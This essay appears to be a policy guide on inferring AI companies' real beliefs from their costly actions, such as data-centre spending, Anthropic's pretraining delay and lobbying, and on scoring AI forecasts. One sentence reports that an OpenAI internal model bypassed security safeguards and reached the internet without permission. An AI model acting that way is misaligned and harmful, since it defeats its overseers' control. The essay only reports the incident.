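A *revealed preference* is what a party's choices, rather than its statements, show about its beliefs or aims. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, when he proposed that economists study what consumers buy instead of speculating about what they feel. If a shopper can afford either tea or coffee and buys coffee, she reveals that she prefers coffee. This inference fails if the shop had no tea. It is also harder to make when the outcome is uncertain, because the choice then depends on both beliefs and stakes. Someone carrying an umbrella may expect rain, or may think rain is unlikely but not want to risk ruining an expensive suit.

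A *costly signal* is an act that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief it suggests. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if less able people find education harder, a degree can identify the able ones even if it taught them nothing. An act that demands the same sacrifice from both groups doesn't distinguish them, however great the sacrifice is.

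Suppose delaying a model by six weeks costs any developer $2 billion in sales. A developer that fears its own model values the added safety at $1.5 billion, so its net cost is $500 million. If delaying also earns a developer a reputation for caution worth $1 billion, the worried developer gains $500 million by delaying, while the unworried one loses $1 billion.

An act is evidence of a belief only so far as someone without the belief would be less likely to do it. In odds form:

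odds after the act = odds before × [P(act, if the company holds the belief) ÷ P(act, if it doesn't)]

An official might start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a company holds the belief it states. If 90% of companies with that belief would take a certain action and 60% of those without it would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and seeing the company take that action should raise the official's estimate to 60%. If 50% of companies with the belief would take a different action but only 5% of the others would, the ratio is 10, and seeing that action should raise the estimate to about 91%. The second action is much better evidence, even though half the companies that hold the belief would not take it.

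Inaction, by contrast, is more informative when the action is common. A company drops to 20% if it fails to do the common thing, but only to about 34% if it fails to do the rare thing.

### What spending on data centres shows

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They also raised their full-year spending plans during the year.

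| | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some people take this as proof that the companies expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that anyone can talk about such a future, but these companies have profitable businesses to lose and finance departments that check their calculations. Chips also lose value quickly. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and investors want a 15% return, one year's purchases of $730 billion have to earn about $290 billion in their first year, after running costs. With slower depreciation of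 15% and a return of 8%, they still have to earn about $170 billion.

These sums show that the companies need AI to become a very large business, but not that they expect it to transform the economy. There are at least four other reasons to spend so much.

One reason a company might invest heavily in AI is fear of losing to competitors. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. A company can think that way and still consider transformative AI unlikely. Suppose it can invest $100 billion, which will bring in $1.5 trillion if transformative AI arrives and $40 billion from ordinary uses if it doesn't. The investment breaks even if the probability of transformative AI is about 4%. An official who sees the company invest can therefore infer that it puts the probability above about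 4%, but not that it expects transformative AI to arrive.

Demand from current customers may also justify much of the spending. Miller (2026) reports in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* that both companies' cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, grew strongly. A company whose customers want more computing power than it can supply has reason to build more, whatever it believes about the future of AI.

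Companies also build with other people's money. In October 2025 Meta announced a $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80%. Meta took an initial lease of only four years, with options to extend, and guaranteed part of the site's value, up to a cap, if it left early. The fourth reason is that this arrangement also limits Meta's potential losses. A company that was certain it would need the building for 20 years would have less use for the option to leave early.

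The spending therefore looks more like the 90%-against-60% case than the 50%-against-5% one. A single company's spending can be more informative. Kahn (2025), in *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?*, describes how investors reacted to results in October 2025. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose as its cloud revenue grew quickly. Meta planned to spend even more on "super-intelligence" with little immediate revenue from it, and its shares fell 9% before the market opened. Existing customers explain less of Meta's spending than Alphabet's, so Meta's is better evidence of what Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes, believes. It is weak evidence of what Meta's other shareholders believe, since they couldn't stop him.

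Changes in spending need the same care, since a cut doesn't always reflect doubt. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, and Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries from outside suppliers. Purchases can also show what a company can't make for itself, as when Huawei bought from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

### Share sales and hiring

Executives of listed American companies must report trades in their own company's shares within two business days. A sale is weak evidence of pessimism, because anyone with most of their wealth in one company has reason to sell some. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sold more than $1 billion of shares in 2025, but that was less than 1% of his holding. He also sold under a plan set up months earlier, as executives often do to avoid accusations of insider trading, so the date of the plan matters more than the date of the sale. Executives much less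 commonly buy shares with their own money or suddenly sell half their holding, so those trades are stronger evidence of what they expect.

Officials can check a developer's claims about automation against its hiring. If a developer tells Congress that AI will do nearly all programming within a year while offering new programmers four-year contracts with large guaranteed payments, an official should ask why. The developer may have a good reason, such as wanting programmers to direct the AI or wanting to keep them away from competitors.

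Purchases of computing power raise a similar question. The interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power given how soon its chief executive expects extremely capable AI. Buying less than the forecast seems to require is some evidence that the company doubts its own forecast. But a developer may be confident that such AI is coming and unsure of the year, and paying for a huge data centre two years before the revenue arrives could bankrupt it. It is therefore hard to tell from purchases alone whether a company doubts that such AI is coming or is only being cautious about the date.

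### What interest rates suggest

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for evidence from people who don't work for AI companies at all. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, an argument they first published in 2023, they point out that people who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save. So do people who expect to be dead. If savers believed in either outcome, lenders would demand higher interest, and long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. In a simple version of the theory:

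real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (growth in consumption × how fast extra consumption loses its value)

If impatience is 1% a year, growth is 2%, there is no risk of extinction and the last term is 1, the real rate is 3%. It would be 31% if people expected growth of 30%, and 8% if they expected growth of 2% and a 5% yearly chance of extinction. Long-term real rates were far below these levels, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, in the next 30 years.

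The argument is useful to officials because bond traders gain nothing by misleading a committee about AI. But betting on higher rates in 20 years ties up money for a long time, so a few well-informed investors may not be able to move the market. The gains from AI might also go to a small number of owners, while workers who fear for their wages save more and push rates down. Rates also respond to government deficits and to borrowing to pay for data centres, so a rise wouldn't prove that savers had changed their minds about AI. Finally, traders may not have the information that developers have.

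Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the market's reaction more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, that means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. If each new model had convinced investors that explosive economic growth was near, one would expect yields to have risen.

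Low interest rates are consistent with record spending on data centres. A small probability of an enormous gain can justify the spending for a technology company, but it raises interest rates only a little. Together, the rates and the spending suggest that officials shouldn't treat the spending as a confident prediction.

### Companies that warn of catastrophe and keep building

Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly warned that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and Anthropic continues to build more powerful AI. He and others who give such warnings may not mean them, or they may mean them and believe somebody else would build the technology if they stopped.

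*The MisAnthropic Statement* compares Anthropic's words with its conduct. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the declaration, which was published in November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using safety as a brand while weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people have signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

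Signing a statement takes little effort, and some signatories have a stake. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. The accusation about racing is the least informative, because a sincere company that distrusted its competitors would race too. The weakened pledges are better evidence of insincerity. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop unilateral commitments to pause. A company is more likely to abandon such a promise if it never intended to keep it, though a sincere company might also drop it if it concluded that a pause by one developer would achieve nothing.

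Amodei gives the other side in two essays. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would mean losing its benefits and "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 staff of leading AI companies described the same pressure, writing that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) recounts critics' reply that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

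Whether a developer can fear AI and still consistently build it depends on how large the risks are. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that a developer might see a 20% chance of things going badly if it moves quickly and a 40% chance if a competitor does. If joining the race gives the developer an even chance of leading, the expected risk falls from 40% to 30%, and joining makes sense. But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that adds 15 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total is 45%, and the developer has increased the danger it was trying to reduce. Joining lowers the overall risk only if the extra hurry adds less than 10 points.

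Amodei writes that Anthropic's example influences other companies more if it is ahead, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A legislator could ask him how much risk he thinks Anthropic has added by speeding up its competitors and how much it has removed, and request the internal analysis behind his answer. It would also be informative if no one at the company had ever done such an analysis. The legislator could also ask what evidence would make the company stop, who would decide, and whether anyone wrote this down before the question came up.

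Somebody can also sincerely believe that others would build AI anyway because the belief is convenient. Policymakers can't tell from a company's conduct whether someone believes this for convenience or came to the view reluctantly. They can only see whether the company acts on the belief when doing so costs it money. A company that builds solely because its competitors do should want rules that bind all of them. Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for limits on using new models to build their successors. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, he also wants states to stay free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does. That position would probably cost Anthropic money, so it is more credible than a general request for regulation. Emails from the company's lobbyists would show whether they are asking for the same thing.

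### Do the warnings help the companies that make them?

Courts have long given extra weight to statements against interest. US federal evidence rules normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception if the original speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to their own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that this exception covers only the damaging parts of a longer account. If a suspect says "I carried the drugs, but they belonged to my boss", the exception may cover the first half but not the second, because blaming the boss helps the suspect.

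When AI companies warn about AI, they often say that their technology could be catastrophic and that careful companies like theirs should therefore build it. Only the first claim sounds damaging to them.

Warning about the dangers of AI can also be good for business. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that talk of extinction makes flawed systems seem all-powerful, which attracts investment and encourages the idea of an arms race with China. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports experts' view that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, when both needed capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that focusing on existential risk draws attention away from present harms such as military uses of AI. Anthropic responded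 that it has called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

There are two good objections to the idea that the warnings are just marketing. If they were such good marketing, more companies would use them, yet Zuckerberg and Huang have both dismissed fears of this kind while their companies spent or earned fortunes on AI. Some of the warnings are also older than the products. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016. Neither had a model to sell. (This says more about what they believed then than about what they believe now.)

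A warning can also help a company attract idealistic researchers and customers who want a careful supplier, while giving legislators a reason to impose expensive rules. Officials will usually learn more from specific admissions than from general warnings, because admitting a specific failure makes the company look bad, whereas a vague danger makes its technology look powerful. Securities filings sometimes contain such admissions, and so does Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's recent delay, which StanislavKrym quotes. Amodei wrote that Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", which implies that its standards in the autumn of 2026 weren't good enough for the model it had been about to train.

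### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted this. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and it could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

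Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote "AI 2027", expects the delay to matter less. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's model suggests that it sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would matter more if the company kept to it. Lifland estimates that it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they use the AI Futures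 Project's model, so their estimate isn't really independent of Lifland's.

These estimates mainly measure how much the delay helps the world. What policymakers can infer from it about Anthropic's beliefs depends on how much the company expected to lose by delaying. The two are related, since a delay that barely slows research also reduces the company's lead only slightly. But Anthropic could still lose weeks of sales from a better model, which Lifland's figure doesn't measure.

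Anthropic's share price doesn't show what the delay cost the company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. On the day of the announcement, its shares opened about 7% higher. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that they closed up almost 16%, adding some $190 billion to the company's value. It attributes the rise partly to greater trust in the company and partly to bargain hunters, because the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. The wider market also rose that day. Moreover, a signal's strength depends on the cost the company expected when it made the decision, and Anthropic may have expected its shares to fall.

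Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause barely delayed its work, and an unworried company would have been nearly as likely to announce it. Someone replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. That is possible, but a pause that coincides with a natural gap isn't exactly fake, so an employee might see nothing to report.

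Anthropic's staff transfers are probably better evidence than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Good researchers are scarce, and a company that only wanted publicity could have got it from the delay alone. Officials would still want to know how many people stayed on the old teams and whether new recruits replaced those who left.

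OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence of what the company believes about long-term danger, because it came after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Many companies would pause after that, including ones that think the long-term danger is exaggerated.

None of this satisfies people who think the technology is too dangerous to build at all. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström may be right about the danger and Amodei may still be sincere, because someone who puts the risk at 15% and someone who puts it at 90% will disagree about whether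 14 days is a serious offer.

### What changes when companies know officials are watching

Once companies learn that officials treat an act as evidence of good faith, even companies that don't believe what they say have a reason to do it. In the earlier example, a reputation for caution was worth $1 billion, and only the worried developer gained from a delay that cost $2 billion in sales. If officials start to reward delays with lighter regulation, raising the value of that reputation to $3 billion, both developers will delay. Suppose that 50% of companies that believe what they say used to do the act, along with 5% of those that don't, and that the second figure now rises to 40%. An official who starts at even odds and sees a company do the act should then be only about 56% confident that the company believes what it says, down from 91% before the change.

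A company can also choose which of its actions the public hears about. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances leave it no choice. A committee could ask a company to list every time in the past two years that staff recommended a delay for safety reasons, with the decision and its estimated cost. The cases in which the company refused to delay would be at least as informative as the examples it would choose itself.

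Following a rule set in advance is harder to do just for show than taking a single action. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. If a company commits in January to wait 14 days after every frontier model, it can't choose to wait only when doing so wouldn't set it back. An outsider with access to its computing logs could check whether it waited.

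Old decisions are useful for the same reason. A budget from 2024 can't have been an attempt to impress a committee formed in 2027.

### Deeds show beliefs, and beliefs can be wrong

Meta renamed itself in 2021 after the "metaverse", a virtual world in which it expected people to work and socialise. Zuckerberg clearly believed in it, but the division responsible has since lost more than $60 billion. In the 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. They were right that the internet would be enormous, but many went bankrupt.

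An official who wants to know whether transformative AI is coming therefore has two steps to take, from the act to the belief and from the belief to the fact, and loses some certainty at each. Suppose a company does the rare thing that 50% of believers and 5% of others would do. Suppose also that insiders would believe in transformative AI 90% of the time if it were really close and 60% of the time if it weren't, because their work and their colleagues encourage the belief. The chance of seeing the act is then 45.5% if transformative AI is close and 32% if it isn't. An official who starts at even odds that transformative AI is close can then be about 97% sure that the company believes it, but only about 59% sure that it is true. (The first figure is above the earlier 91% because most insiders in this example would hold the belief anyway.)

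The second step is stronger when insiders have seen something that outsiders haven't, such as the results of an unreleased model, than when both groups are reading the same published charts. Once enough executives' forecasts have come due, they help show how often such beliefs turn out right.

### Records to ask for

Much of the relevant conduct is private. The most useful records are those a company made for its own purposes before anyone in government asked.

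| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal budgets and computing logs | How much staff time and computing power goes to safety; what the chips did during an announced pause | The company may label ordinary product work as safety |
| Investment cases put to the board | The scenarios and probabilities used to justify a data centre | Managers may write whatever wins approval |
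| Contracts for chips, power and buildings | How long the company is committed and who loses if demand falls | The supplier may have insisted on the terms |
| Insurance policies and applications | Which risks the company wanted covered and what it told the insurer | Insurers may not offer cover for the worst risks |
| Security spending | Whether the company protects model weights as though their theft would be a disaster | Spending more doesn't guarantee better protection |
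| Pay plans and executives' share-sale plans | What the company rewards; when executives decided to sell | Most people sell to diversify |
| Lobbying instructions and draft amendments | Whether the company asks for the rules it praises in public | A trade association may do the asking |

Contracts can be revealing because both sides expect to be held to them. The AI Now Institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. People usually use the term to mean AI that matches humans in all areas. A legislator who hears an executive say that AGI is near could ask which definition the executive means.

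For each record, the committee should write down beforehand what it would expect to find if the company meant what it said, and what it would expect if the company didn't. If the two lists are the same, it can leave that record out of the request. Anthropic's delay is an easy place to start. The company said it mainly wanted time to improve security and alignment, so its budgets and staffing for both should differ between October and January. The committee could ask for the figures for both months, along with the training schedule as it stood before the announcement.

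## Scoring past claims and forecasts

Anthropic's budgets may show whether the company believes its own warnings, but not whether the warnings are right. To help judge whether they are, officials can check how often the people giving them have been right before. Goldman thought such track records might be a novice's best evidence. But few statements about AI are as easy to check as his example, a predicted eclipse, and most need to be rewritten before anyone can check them.

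### Turning a statement into a score

To score a statement, an official needs an event, a date, a probability and a judge. "AI will soon replace junior programmers" has none of these. A scorable version is "There is a 70% chance that at the end of 2027 American companies will employ fewer than half as many programmers under 26 as they did at the end of 2024." A named labour economist would decide the outcome from payroll records.

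Forecasters have a reason to be vague. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland points out that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are valuable even when each is unlikely. If a company won't make its forecast specific, an outsider can. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term precisely enough to test the forecast. Its author gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but puts the chance that the forecast comes true at about 6%. Anthropic gave no probability, so only the Redwood author's estimate can be scored.

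The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring formula in 1950. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is

(p − o)²

Someone who says 80% pays 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Now take a forecaster who privately believes the chance is 30%:

- By saying 0.3, she expects to pay 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.
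- By saying 0.8, she expects to pay 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46.

Someone who believes an event has probability p and reports r has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second term depends on her report, and it is zero only when r = p, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. A formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Many reasonable-looking formulas don't have it. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was 30% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying that the event was impossible.

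The Brier score does a poor job of separating very small probabilities. If one expert gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen, their penalties differ by about 0.0001. A logarithmic score, whose penalty is −log p when the event happens, separates the two forecasts better, but only after the catastrophe.

### How many forecasts it takes

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If 30% of bills pass, somebody who gives every bill a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a legislator which bills are more likely to pass.

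A handful of forecasts is weak evidence of a forecaster's reliability. An official may need to tell a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one whose "80%" events happen only 60% of the time. Over ten such forecasts, the calibrated one has a 68% chance of getting at least eight right, and the overconfident one has a 17% chance. An official who started at even odds should be about 80% sure of having found the calibrated one after seeing eight or more correct, but only 57% sure after a single correct forecast. With 100 forecasts, a pass mark of 71 correct would misjudge either forecaster no more than about 2% of the time.

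These sums assume the forecasts are independent. Ten predictions about AI test scores in the same year aren't, because one unexpected advance could make all ten wrong.

### What a stake does to a forecast

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only for people who care about nothing but the score. An executive whose forecast moves investors or legislators has other things to gain. Let λ be how much the executive cares about the score, and let each unit of reported probability bring influence worth k. An executive who believes p and reports r then expects

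k × r − λ × [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²]

This is highest when r = p + k/(2λ). With p = 0.3, k = 4 and λ = 10, the executive's best report is 0.5. Raising the report from 0.3 to 0.5 gains 0.8 in influence and loses 0.4 in score. Raising it further to 0.6 would gain another 0.4 in influence but lose another 0.5 in score.

An official who knows k and λ can subtract 0.2 from every probability this executive reports. In the cheap-talk model, the developer responded to such a discount by exaggerating more, but here the scoring penalty for further exaggeration would exceed the gain. The correction fails when the executive reports 100%, because an executive whose real estimate is 80% or higher will always report 100%. The official then learns only that the estimate is at least 80%.

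An unknown stake is a bigger problem. If k could be 0, 4 or 8, a report of 50% could come from somebody who believes 50%, 30% or 10%. Officials can look up an executive's shares but not a private hope of winning a defence contract. Raising λ helps even when k is unknown. At λ = 100, the three possible exaggerations are only 0, 2 and 4 percentage points. A committee could raise λ a little, with almost no effort, by publishing every witness's past scores at the start of a hearing. The formula also covers understatement, since k is negative for a company that gains when officials think a danger is remote.

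### Earning trust in order to spend it

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers an official who repeatedly takes advice from the same person without knowing whether that person is a friend, who wants what the official wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each decision, the official finds out whether the advice was accurate. The enemy does best by giving accurate advice for a while and then lying when a decision is important enough to justify losing the official's trust.

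Suppose an enemy would gain $1 million by lying on each of ten routine questions and $50 million by lying on the eleventh. If one exposed lie would end its influence, it will answer the first ten truthfully. A friend would do the same, so the official can't tell from ten correct answers whether the source is a friend or an enemy.

A company's good record on small questions is therefore weak evidence of its honesty on large ones, though it may still show competence. Officials should give more weight to past answers when a false one would have greatly benefited the company. They can also divide a large decision into smaller ones, so that no single lie gains the company enough to justify risking its whole reputation. If a developer asks to release a model to 100 million people, a regulator could allow 100,000 at first and compare what happens with what the developer forecast.

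### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. The penalties in the last row are calculated as if each group were a single forecaster.

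| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.58 | 0.82 |

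The domain experts did better on all four, though still badly. Both groups were too optimistic about green energy, however, so forecasters are not always too cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend line. A committee could put the trend line next to every expert forecast it receives and ask the expert to explain the difference.

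The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views about catastrophe. The answered questions therefore can't show whether the sceptics or the concerned experts were right in their later collaboration.

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have instead been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters overestimated benchmark scores. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who registered predictions in December 2024 found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. An official who adjusted every forecast upwards because of the 2022 tournament would have made the 2025 benchmark forecasts less accurate.

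### What executives predicted

Anyone can make an executive look prophetic or foolish by choosing which forecasts to quote, so the choice should follow a rule. The table lists one dated forecast from the head of each of four leading developers, all made in January 2025.

| Who | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | Expired. "May" can't be wrong, and "materially" has no measure |
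| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI that works as a mid-level engineer, "probably" in 2025 | Expired. He named no test of "mid-level" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful capabilities" in two to three years | Open until January 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in "probably" three to five years | Open until January 2030 |

Both expired forecasts are about important events, but a judge would have to invent a definition before grading either. AI agents were writing a lot of code by the end of 2025, so a generous judge might say both men were right.

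Amodei made a more precise forecast on 10 March 2025. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might write essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant. That October he said the 90% figure was true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted it was true even within Anthropic.

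For programmers in general, the forecast was wrong. In February 2026, METR (2026) put the share of commits (saved changes to code) made by Anthropic's Claude Code on GitHub, the main site where programmers store their work, at about 4%. Other companies sell similar tools, and programmers also submit AI-written code under their own names, so AI's real share was higher, but probably still far below 90%. If "will be" meant a 90% probability, Amodei's penalty is 0.81 for programmers in general and 0.01 if one accepts his account of Anthropic. A judge appointed in March 2025 would have asked him whether he meant programmers in general or only those at Anthropic.

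An executive can also make some forecasts come true. Anthropic could raise the share of its code that AI writes by telling its staff to use AI more, whether or not this helped them. Even from an accurate forecast of that share, policymakers would learn little about output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI tools made coding more productive, but that the gains didn't fully carry over into more software. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck.

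### What sceptics predicted

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold were also wrong, though they had no obvious stake in the answer. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. GPT-4 got this example right within about a year. LeCun had a stake, since he favoured a rival approach to AI, but that stake led him to underestimate the technology his own employer was building.

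Some sceptics have put their current views on record. The post *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027 "AI is still not meaningfully self-improving" and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. Both forecasts could be hard to grade, because "meaningfully" and "particularly" are as open to interpretation as Altman's "materially".

Sceptics and enthusiasts also disagree about what a trend can prove. Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that AI companies' revenue is growing so fast that people who expect very slow progress now have the burden of proof. One commenter replies that extending a trend without explaining its cause is "mysticism". The tournament partly supports both. Trend lines were hard to beat over two or three years, but many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. Nobody has yet scored a trend line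 on whether AI will transform the economy.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tried to make the forecasts in *AI 2027* (2025) as concrete and quantitative as possible, which allowed them to grade themselves a year later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had AI's best score on a test of fixing real software problems rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

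The grade depends on how the graders combine the results. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. A plain average over the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their reason is sensible, and the method they chose makes them look worse. Another forecaster with the same freedom might choose a flattering method, so the method should be published before the results.

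One component, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, scored only 17%. The essay on the blog Second Thoughts at first took this to mean that the speed-up was 17% of what "AI 2027" had predicted. The forecasters explained in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. It grew about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower base, and by the end of 2025 it had reached roughly the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. The forecast therefore looks worse if graded on the level of the speed-up than on its growth.

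The scenario's title caused a similar misunderstanding. In a note added in November 2025, the authors wrote that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, still thinks AGI probably won't arrive in 2027.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews an older forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, written in 2021 about the next five years, and finds it mostly right. Among the misses, he expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The reviewer, Scott Alexander, co-wrote "AI 2027", so he isn't neutral, but readers can check the dates themselves.

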